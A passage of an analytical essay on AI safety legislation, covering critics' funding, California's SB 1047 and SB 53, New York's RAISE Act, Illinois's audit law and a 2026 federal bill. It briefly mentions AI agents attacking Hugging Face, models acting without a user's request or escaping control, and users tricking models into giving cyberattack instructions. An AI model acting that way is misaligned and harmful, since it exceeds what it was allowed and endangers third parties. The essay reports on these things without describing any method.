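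The courtroom analogy is also imperfect because a judge can take as long as needed to hear both sides and can punish lawyers who misstate the law. Green-Lowe guesses that congressional staff have only minutes, which is enough time to check a disputed quotation but not a forecast about the First Amendment. Opposed critics may also miss the same problem, as the wrong citation shows.

### Who pays the critics

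Three of the four hostile critics worked, or had worked, for organisations that the industrialist Charles Koch founded or financed. Koch co-founded Cato in the 1970s and has long supported Mercatus. Chilson came to the Abundance Institute from Stand Together, Koch's philanthropic network. Cato gets most of its money from individuals, though Google has named Cato among the groups it supports.

On the other side, the Center for AI Policy relied mainly on individual donors, whom it did not name. Several had made their money in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It received seed funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype who has spent heavily on AI safety, and it refused money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware. Mowshowitz has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money.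 He and the bill's authors moved in the same small circle, though that does not make his reading of the bill wrong. The Institute for Law & AI, whose lawyers come closest to the critics Mowshowitz wanted, has received grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety.

Other critics have more than one employer. Kevin Frazier, the Texas fellow who warned of zombie laws, is also an adjunct research fellow at the Cato Institute, according to its *Cato Expert*. Ball now works for OpenAI.

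Money probably explains less of this than it seems to. Libertarians opposed licensing long before language models existed, and donors look for people who already agree with them. Cato's analysts have also kept to their views when doing so lost them allies on the right. Cato attacked a 291-page federal draft that was supposed to protect conservatives along with children, creators and communities, and its writers treated the Trump administration's use of export controls against Fable 5 as a threat to free speech. They follow an ideology rather than a party, which makes them honest and predictable.

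An independent critic therefore needs more than funding free of conflicts of interest. A critic with no donors can still condemn every bill, which gives a legislator no useful information. Readers need to know a critic's aims as well as the source of the money, since Calvert's result depends on a known bias, and in 2024 Ball's readers did not know his main bias. It also matters whether the critic can withstand the consequences of an unwelcome verdict. An analyst at a libertarian institute who praised a permit system would puzzle the donors, and an AI safety lawyer who called a popular bill void might lose friends and the next grant. The best evidence that a critic can withstand such consequences is a record of published verdicts on many bills, including some that surprised the critic's own side.

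The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is one attempt at this kind of work. It annotates OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier AI and finds that most of what the scheme needs to function, including the institutions that would assess models, does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. It also notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, whereas the government could under Anthropic's rival plan. The author intends to examine Anthropic's plan next, so readers will be able to see whether both companies get the same treatment.

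The Center for AI Policy also offers free feedback on draft legislation from volunteers with expertise in the technology, law and policy. This is one of two activities it continued after running out of money. The feedback is confidential, so nobody outside the offices that request it can judge its quality.

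## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

Congress never took up the Center for AI Policy's model bill, so nobody can know whether better drafting would have helped it pass. California's SB 1047 is a better test. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 with help from AI researchers and lawyers. Committee staff in both chambers reviewed the text, and both chambers passed the bill before Governor Newsom vetoed it. If AI safety bills fail mainly because their authors don't understand legislation, this one should have had an easier time.

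### Who wrote it

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, was a deputy city attorney before he entered politics. He became interested in AI risk by talking to people at local gatherings, and in 2023 he published an intent bill, which states a purpose and leaves the details for later. Nathan Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener then looked for organisations to help him write the full text. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of the research organisation that Dan Hendrycks directs. The bill's three sponsors were the fund, a youth group called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit.

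Accounts differ on how much of the bill the sponsors wrote. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, Calvin said the sponsors supplied technical advice and language, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, claimed that Hendrycks and his organisation had drafted the bill "in all but name". Both could be right, since Wiener could have made the final decisions on a text that others mostly wrote. Economic Security came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which got much of its account from anonymous supporters of the bill.

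Ball also pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services if the bill had passed. Hendrycks announced that he would divest, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that he gave up about $20 million in shares.

The bill therefore drew on technical knowledge, at least two lawyers and a senator who knew how to pass laws. The staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee also helped, working with Wiener and others to write a new definition of AI that combined wording from NIST and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

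Mistakes got through anyway. The same staff found the leftover words "in 2024" in the bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations. Read literally, the words might have limited the threshold to models trained in 2024, although the law could not have taken effect before January 2025. Wiener agreed to delete them.

The phrase also appeared, apparently on purpose, in a backup test that covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of performance, so the test would gradually have covered models trained with fewer operations. It relied on "commonly used" benchmarks, and the staff asked who would decide which ones qualified.

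### What the critics got right

Critics attacked nearly every part of the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) checked four of their main claims against the bill's text. Legislative staff had already answered some complaints in the Senate analysis and in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* listed the last big set of changes to the bill.

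| Provision | Early text | Criticism | Accurate? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for weaker models | Developers who could rule out dangerous capabilities escaped most duties | California Chamber of Commerce and allies: nobody could train a model without first proving it safe | No | Assembly committee removed the exemption in June |
| Altered models | Original developer stayed responsible however much others altered a model | Open-source developers: they would answer for strangers' work | Yes | Anyone spending $10 million or more on fine-tuning became responsible instead |
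| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to switch off a model and its copies | Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist: this would kill open-source AI | Partly | Duty limited to models the developer controls |
| Perjury | Developers certified safety findings under penalty of perjury | Y Combinator, a startup investor: developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | No | Ordinary civil liability for false statements |
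| Frontier Model Division | New state office would issue guidance and accredit auditors | Anthropic: California might not find the money or staff. Ball: interest groups would use it | A forecast | Main duties moved to an existing agency |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Caltech researchers: such certainty is virtually impossible | No | "Reasonable care" |
| Developers covered | 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Chamber of Progress, a trade group: severe penalties for new developers | Mostly not | Added a minimum training cost of $100 million |
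| Penalties before harm | Attorney General could seek fines before anyone was hurt | Anthropic: enforcement should wait for harm | Yes, by design | Fines only for actual harm or an imminent threat |

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model that it hasn't trained. Senate staff replied that developers only had to determine whether they could rule out danger. If they couldn't, which staff expected to be the usual case, they could still train the model after adopting security measures. The coalition was attacking a provision that mostly spared its members work, and removing it made the bill stricter for any developer who could have claimed it.

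The complaint about perjury was also wrong. Perjury in California requires wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have counted. Brookings grants that an ambitious prosecutor might have abused the clause, but doubts that removing it made much difference, since perjury convictions are rare. A drafter with more experience of public campaigns might have left the word out, because it added little legal force and let opponents talk about founders in prison.

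Li had a better case on the shutdown requirement, since developers can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Brookings says early versions unambiguously limited the requirement to models under a developer's control, but in April the Senate staff described it as covering all copies and derivatives "on all computers and storage devices". In June the Assembly staff assured open-source developers that they could "rest easy", but the amended text in the same document applied the limit only to derivatives and listed "a covered model" separately, without the limit. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Li's claim was false. Brookings was more careful and called the text ambiguous, and the final amendments fixed it by adding the missing words.

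The rule on altered models had a more serious flaw. Under the May version, a company could take somebody else's model, train it as much as it liked and leave the original developer responsible for the result. In June the committee made anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations (30% of the main threshold) on fine-tuning responsible for the new model, and the August amendments added the $10 million minimum. These changes dealt with expensive alterations, but Brookings notes that people had removed the safeguards from open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. After a change like that, the original developer would still have been responsible if it had failed to take reasonable care and its model had materially enabled a disaster. The sponsors wanted that result, but many open-source developers could not accept it, however it was worded.

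The final text supports Brookings on small companies. A startup that spent less than $100 million on training, or less than $10 million on fine-tuning, had no duties as a developer. But Brookings overlooks the backup test when it says the original definition depended only on computation. A startup reading the bill in March 2024 had some reason to worry about what that test would cover in five years.

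AI researchers also helped write a technical mistake into their own bill. An earlier version required developers to specify their safety tests before training began. Calvin explains in a summary of the August amendments that testing is often iterative and that a developer may not know in advance which tests a model will need. The final bill instead required records of the tests before release. After companies warned of unintended consequences, the bill also dropped a rule that would have made developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices.

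Lack of expertise caused some of SB 1047's problems, but opposition grew even though legislators corrected the worst drafting faults before the final vote. The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, then approved the narrower final version 29 to 9. The Assembly passed that version 49 to 15. Calvin thought many opponents cared less about the details than about stopping any regulation of models before other states copied it. But he was a sponsor guessing at his opponents' motives, and some of the later opposition may have come from people who had only just heard of the bill.

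### Anthropic's requests and Ball's reply

Unlike most large developers, Anthropic asked for specific changes. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Many people took this offer for opposition, though Calvin says the company had been neutral until then. Besides objecting to the Division and to early enforcement, Anthropic wanted courts to give more weight to the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding who was liable. It also wanted to drop a rule requiring data centres to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model.

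Wiener accepted much of this but kept the rule for data centres. Calvin adds that California's large budget deficit was another reason not to create a new office. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. He said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had asked for.

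Brookings thinks the limit on enforcement significantly weakened the bill, because the Attorney General could no longer sue over careless practices until a disaster had happened or was imminent. Calvin's summary suggests the limit weakened the bill somewhat less. Calvin describes a limit on fines and says courts could still issue injunctions under California's usual rules, which require a threat of irreparable injury.

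Ball thought the amendments left the main faults in place. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that the Frontier Model Division still existed in all but name. He was largely right, since by Calvin's account the Government Operations Agency took over the division's three most important jobs: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, expanded from five members to nine, would oversee the work. Ball expected the guidance to become binding in practice, because a jury deciding whether a developer had been careful would probably look at it.

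Ball also complained that the bill's standards were still unclear. He said a "critical harm" could include giving precise instructions for a cyberattack, which users can trick nearly any model into doing. But instructions alone would not have counted, because a critical harm required mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. His objection about liability was stronger. A court would have considered other factors besides the safety plan, so a developer who followed a good plan could still have lost. Ball feared that this would amount to strict liability, especially for open models. Supporters answered that reasonable care is the ordinary test for negligence and that AI companies already owe it. If so, the bill would have added less to their liability than either side suggested.

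Better wording could not have satisfied Ball in 2024, because he did not believe AI was already dangerous enough to warrant the bill. He conceded in his article that if it were, SB 1047 as amended would be among the lightest ways to deal with the danger. He also admitted that part of his reaction came from having to face any compromise on a bill he had always considered fundamentally flawed.

### The veto

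Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He did not object to the clauses that critics had disputed for months.

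Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone actually believed the bill should have covered smaller models. It blamed the veto on wealthy opponents, above all Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election. But the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had already made the argument in the spring, when it told the Senate that the bill failed to address "small but malicious models" while burdening large, responsible ones. The coalition might not have supported a bill that covered both. Donors may well have influenced Newsom, though the blog's evidence is circumstantial and comes from the losing side.

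Newsom had a reasonable objection to using cost as a measure of danger. Wiener used computation because a model's average performance rises predictably with the amount used to train it, and because no developer was thought to have gone much beyond 10^25 operations. That reasoning was sound in early 2024. But o1, which OpenAI released two weeks before the veto, got some of its skill from computation it used while answering, which the bill's threshold did not count. Newsom's objection would have justified adding a second test based on what a model can do, but it is a weak reason to leave the largest models alone.

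### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to advise him on frontier models. Its leaders were Li, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist and dean at Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025, took comments, and finished it in June. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the recommendations mostly mirrored the bill Newsom had vetoed, but left out any serious discussion of legal liability.

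Wiener used the report as the basis for SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, joined Encode Justice and Economic Security as a sponsor. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. Transformer reports that industry lobbyists had stopped warning about liability and prison and now complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

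They won more concessions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had voted 10–0 for SB 53, but by September 2025 its staff had listed a dozen ways later amendments had narrowed it. Wiener gave up independent audits, which would not have begun until 2030. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The bill no longer protected whistleblowers who were contractors or required companies to publish their assessments of models they used only internally. The audits were dropped even though the working group had given the bill the backing of well-known experts, including a leading opponent of SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

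New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then amends it. Governor Kathy Hochul used this practice in December to replace most of RAISE with rules modelled on SB 53. She kept RAISE's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, but dropped the ban on unsafe releases. The rewritten law takes effect in January 2027.

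| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
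| Independent audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53's fines are much weaker than those in SB 1047. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. The smallest companies that SB 53 can fine have just over $500 million in annual revenue, so they would pay at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation.

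Regulators also lost early warnings. SB 1047 counted the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in 2026 would have been much more likely to qualify under that definition than under SB 53.

In return, California got a law, SB 53, under which a large developer that breaks its own safety framework risks a fine. Previously, a company could publish a safety policy and then ignore it. The law also protects employees responsible for safety if they report a catastrophic danger. Transformer adds that published frameworks could help juries decide what counts as reasonable care, so some of the liability that SB 1047's sponsors wanted might return through ordinary lawsuits. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard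 of safety, so its effect depends on what companies commit to in their frameworks. Bullock reports that xAI complies with the law through a cursory document.

After the veto, Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. SB 53 kept the whistleblower and transparency provisions, along with CalCompute. Perhaps Wiener could have passed a similar bill in 2024 if he had proposed it first. But it might have attracted the same lobbyists, and he would have had no stricter bill to compare it with. SB 53 repeatedly lost provisions even though it began without the liability rules that opponents had attacked most.

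### Illinois and the shortage of auditors

Illinois restored the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which the General Assembly sent to the governor on 26 June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower rules begin in January 2027, and large developers have until January 2028 to comply with the rules on frameworks and audits. The firm considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because companies release frontier models nationwide.

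MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' common approach and calls it "reverse federalism". In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. OpenAI may have since lost patience with Congress. It may also find state laws easier to accept when they mostly require documents the company already publishes.

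In committee, Senator John Curran, a Republican, objected that nothing in the Illinois bill would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor, according to CNHI. Legislators then added rules on who may audit a company and what the audit must include. They took advice from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, which is about as wide a range of expertise as any of these bills received. TechNet, a trade group, still objected that private auditors would make subjective judgments without national standards or certification.

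Bullock also considers the audit standards vague, and the act's wording supports him. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to an established set of rules. AI safety has no equivalent, so an auditor in 2028 may have to decide what the phrase means. The act is clearer about independence and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must also publish a high-level summary of each audit within 30 days of receiving it.

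*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more optimistic and predicts that the law will encourage auditors to develop the missing expertise and standards. The history of accounting offers some support for this. American accountants adopted their generally accepted auditing standards in the late 1940s, more than a decade after federal law began requiring audits of companies that sold shares to the public.

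The center also points out that an audit under SB 315 checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, and better auditors could not solve this problem. Some companies promise only that they "may" consult outside experts, and no auditor can catch them breaking such a promise. The rule also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to make the framework less specific, since an auditor could find that the company had broken any firm commitment. If xAI's framework stayed as thin as Bullock describes, the company could pass its audit easily.

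Two California bills address the shortage of auditors by trying to increase the supply. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state license independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess an AI developer's safety practices. Developers could choose whether to seek certification, and the original version gave those who did a defence against some lawsuits. The bill resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed in 2019, in which the government sets the goals and private regulators compete to work out the methods. Competition could produce better tests than a state agency would write, but it could also lead developers to choose the most lenient organisation. The scheme therefore depends on the state's willingness to revoke licences.

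AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is more modest. It would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence, and it would let the public report misconduct. That would answer Curran's objection about his neighbour, but California doesn't require frontier developers to be audited, because Wiener had to remove that requirement from SB 53. Illinois does require audits but has no licensed profession to carry them out. Neither California bill would require companies to write frameworks detailed enough for an auditor to check.

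## Criticism and revision of a federal AI bill in 2026

On 4 June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, intended to create the profession of AI auditors that Illinois lacks. The draft would have had the federal government license private auditors to examine the largest AI developers, and would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Seven weeks later, after much criticism, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Both texts and much of the criticism are public, so this is an unusually good chance to see which complaints the sponsors acted on.

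### The discussion draft

The draft had 269 pages and 45 sections, many on other subjects, such as AI lessons in schools and job-market data. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported its release. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Obernolte inviting comments from experts and the public before the bill was formally introduced.

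The draft's safety rules built on existing state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a company that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year would have had to publish a safety framework. The draft's deadlines for reporting incidents, as given in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), were the same as California's. Bullock found that the sponsors had copied some of the transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53.

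The draft's auditing rules went further than any state's. An independent verification organisation would have examined each large developer every six months. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, it would also have judged whether the developer's precautions were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models that companies volunteer, would have licensed these organisations and written the audit rules. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, points out that the government could not have vetoed a model's release, and that the draft shielded the auditors from liability.

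In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarks. It said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft did not explain how this differed from being "preempted".

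Trahan defended the bargain in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She said she would accept preemption only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard, and called the draft an opening bid. She wanted the three-year limit because it would force Congress to check whether the law was working.

Few of the groups that usually support AI regulation were persuaded. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called preemption a "generational mistake", and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also opposed it, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports some industry resistance to the audits.

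### Bullock's critique

Bullock published the most instructive critique later in June. He began with the draft's strengths, arguing that its main advantage over the state laws was that a federal agency could write detailed rules. For instance, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, while California has no realistic way to make xAI improve its cursory framework.

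Bullock's main objection was to the draft's phrase "specifically regulating". No existing federal preemption law uses it, so no court has decided what it means. Bullock compared it with phrases that courts have interpreted. Some federal statutes override any state law "relating to" a subject, including laws that merely mention it. The CAN-SPAM Act, which governs junk email, overrides state laws only if they "expressly regulate" its subject, so a judge can decide by reading the state law. "Specifically regulating" seemed to fall between the two, and Bullock expected judges to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its text.

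Bullock drew partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for running slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of certain meat and argued that a sales ban was not such a rule, but the Court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Otherwise, any state could have avoided preemption by rewriting its slaughterhouse rules as sales rules. Bullock was wrong that the California law was about inhumanely raised pigs (it concerned pigs that could not walk), but he was right about the reasoning.

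The same reasoning could affect a state law that requires chatbot operators to protect children. Such a law appears to regulate deployment, but if operators can comply only by having the model trained differently, a court might decide that it really regulates development. Bullock listed Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act among the laws that might or might not survive. He thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law that, among other things, prohibits developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He was more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks became harder to deny.

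The second fault was that the draft's whistleblower protection covered only employees who reported a violation of federal law. An engineer might discover that a model could help someone design a pathogen, while the company broke no law by continuing to use it internally. If the engineer told a federal agency, the draft would not have stopped the company from firing them. State law in California, where most of these employees work, already protected those who did report a violation. Bullock recommended copying a bill by Republican Senator Chuck Grassley that also covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public.

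Bullock's third criticism was that an audit might have no consequences. CAISI could have fined a company for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records. But if the auditor found the company's precautions seriously inadequate, nothing in the draft clearly required the company to improve them. CAISI might have tried to create that duty by regulation, but Bullock doubted that courts would allow it, given their recent scepticism about agencies that read their own powers broadly. Bullock therefore wanted Congress to write the duty into the statute.

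He concluded that the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. Preemption was the deciding fault, since he thought the other two, a weak whistleblower rule and a weak audit rule, were slightly better than no rules at all. He said the bill would be a very reasonable compromise if it overrode only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and replaced them with strong federal ones.

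Bullock's criticism was close to what Mowshowitz had asked of critics in 2024. He said which clauses were faulty, how confident he was about each state law, and how to fix the text. But his verdict also depended on a political forecast that legal skill could not settle. If the states would have passed nothing stronger by 2029, they would have lost much less under the draft than he feared.

### The July bill

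The sponsors introduced the new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It has 74 pages. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the sponsors split the rest of the draft into separate bills by subject so that each would go to the right committee. A single bill might have needed to go through eight committees.

| Issue | June draft | Criticism | July bill | Result |
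|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of preemption | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model | Unclear and too broad (Bullock) | Three subjects: transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Adopted |
| Child safety laws | Not clearly exempt | Some might fall (Bullock) | Exempt | Adopted |
| Preemption in principle | Three years | States should keep their powers (ARI, AFL-CIO) | Narrower, but permanent | Partly adopted |
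| Audit findings | No clear duty to act on them | Needs a penalty in the statute (Bullock) | Duty to respond in writing | Partly adopted |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they reported a violation | Should cover lawful dangers too (Bullock) | No protection | Ignored |
| End date for preemption | Three years | None: Trahan had defended it | None | Newly created fault |
| Which companies count as large | Revenue test | Not a main complaint | Revenue and spending tests, both required | Newly created fault |
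| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year | Not a main complaint | New under secretary with no budget | Newly created fault |

The timetable is the most improved part of the audit rules. A licensed auditor must send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the auditor has another seven to say whether that response is enough. The developer must send the auditor's opinion to the government. A company that skips any of these steps risks a fine of up to $1 million a day.

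A company that completes the paperwork and then does very little is harder to punish. The bill orders the regulator to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". This may be the power Bullock wanted, but the phrase appears among the rules for licensing auditors, so it could refer to correcting auditors rather than companies. The consequences are clear only in an emergency, when an auditor that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

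The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, a power that is the largest addition to the bill. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but generally couldn't go to court until the order was final. Federal officials, including the president, could not restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This limit would have made the sudden order against Fable 5 harder to issue, unless officials had given a different reason.

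The sponsors also shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, which matches New York's. The bill counts stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt.

### Faults in the new text

Some of the new mistakes are clerical. The copy of the bill on Trahan's website gives the compute threshold as "10 × 26" operations instead of 10^26. Read literally, that is 260 operations, and a phone performs billions per second. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the correct figure, and a judge would almost certainly correct the error. The bill also numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but later sections refer to them by letter, possibly because an earlier version used letters. The definition of a frontier developer therefore relies on a "subsection (l)" that does not exist.

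A more serious defect is that the regulator may raise the threshold but not lower it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation. The bill even requires the regulator to consider such efficiency gains, which would usually be a reason to lower the threshold. King suggests allowing changes in either direction and adding a second test based on benchmark scores, with the Commerce Department choosing the benchmarks. SB 1047's backup test did not specify who would choose its benchmarks.

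King also criticises the size tests. A "large" developer must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A "very large" one, the only kind that needs a licensed auditor, must have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A start-up that spent $12 billion on research before selling anything would fail both revenue tests, so it would not even have to publish a framework. King would require companies to meet either the revenue or the spending condition. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, praised the spending test because it spares smaller companies, but that reason does not apply to a company that has spent $12 billion.

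The tests also count a company's affiliates, which should stop it from avoiding them by dividing its revenue among subsidiaries. But the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", while SB 53 also covers direct control. Read literally, the federal definition leaves out directly owned subsidiaries, the most common kind.

The bill's worst problem is timing. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* argues that state rules would lapse immediately while the federal auditing system took years to set up. The bill's deadlines support much of this criticism. The regulator has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an auditor. If the rules take the full 180 days, nobody has to hire one until at least 18 months after the bill becomes law. Large developers have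 a year to publish frameworks that California already requires, and the government has six months to set up a system for receiving incident reports.

The draft probably had the same gap, since Trahan told Hendrix that its preemption would expire in December 2029 if the bill passed in late 2026. But the July bill's preemption has no end date, so any mistake in it would last until Congress passed another law.

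The sponsors had replaced a phrase of unsettled meaning, but the word "new" in that clause is also uncertain. States may not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects. King takes this to mean new state laws, while the sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. The word "enforce" supports the sponsors' reading, but California's obligations took effect in January 2026, and a court would have to decide whether they are new.

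ARI also worries that the clause could reach laws protecting patients and consumers. ARI doesn't quote the wording, but the part on incident reports fits the complaint. Its heading refers to frontier AI, but its text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophes. A state might no longer be able to require makers of diagnostic software to report patient injuries, even though the federal reporting rules apply only to frontier developers.

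Finally, the bill gives most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office it creates in a single definition. It provides no budget or special hiring powers, and the only fees it authorises are meant to pay for registering large developers. The official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and set up two reporting systems. Congressional staff had asked the Center for AI Policy which department would run its proposed agency. The FRONTIER Act specifies the department, but not how many people the office would employ or what they would cost.

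### Why the text changed

The sponsors credited outside comments with shaping the bill. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes seven weeks of feedback that narrowed preemption and sharpened the rules on audits and reporting. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, thanked researchers, experts and civil society advocates and said the process had worked. Politicians have a reason to thank groups whose support they want, and neither statement ties a particular change to a particular critic.

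Preemption had so many opponents that Bullock can't take sole credit for narrowing it. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to King. ARI was already running advertisements in Trahan's state. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Trahan was unlikely to pass an AI safety bill that her own party's specialists rejected.

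Bullock more plausibly influenced the bill's wording. The unions and ARI objected to preemption as such, which put pressure on the sponsors to narrow it but didn't show them how far. Bullock had named three subjects on which federal rules could fairly replace state ones, and the July bill preempts state rules on those same three. The sponsors might have chosen the same three without him, because they are also the main things the bill regulates. But his article showed them a version of preemption that some critics would accept.

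By contrast, the July bill did not adopt his advice on whistleblowers, although Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix both that section and the one on audits. The reason may have been procedural, since the July bill revises the parts of the draft that concern commerce, and committees that handle employment are often responsible for protection from dismissal. The sponsors may have planned to put that protection in another bill. The July bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so an engineer could use that system, but the company could still fire them if it found out.

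Committee boundaries may also explain why CAISI disappeared. The June text of a separate bill (House Science Committee, 2026) sets up a similarly named centre, so the sponsors may have needed another official to run the safety rules. If so, they created the weakly supported office to solve a problem that few outside critics would have noticed.

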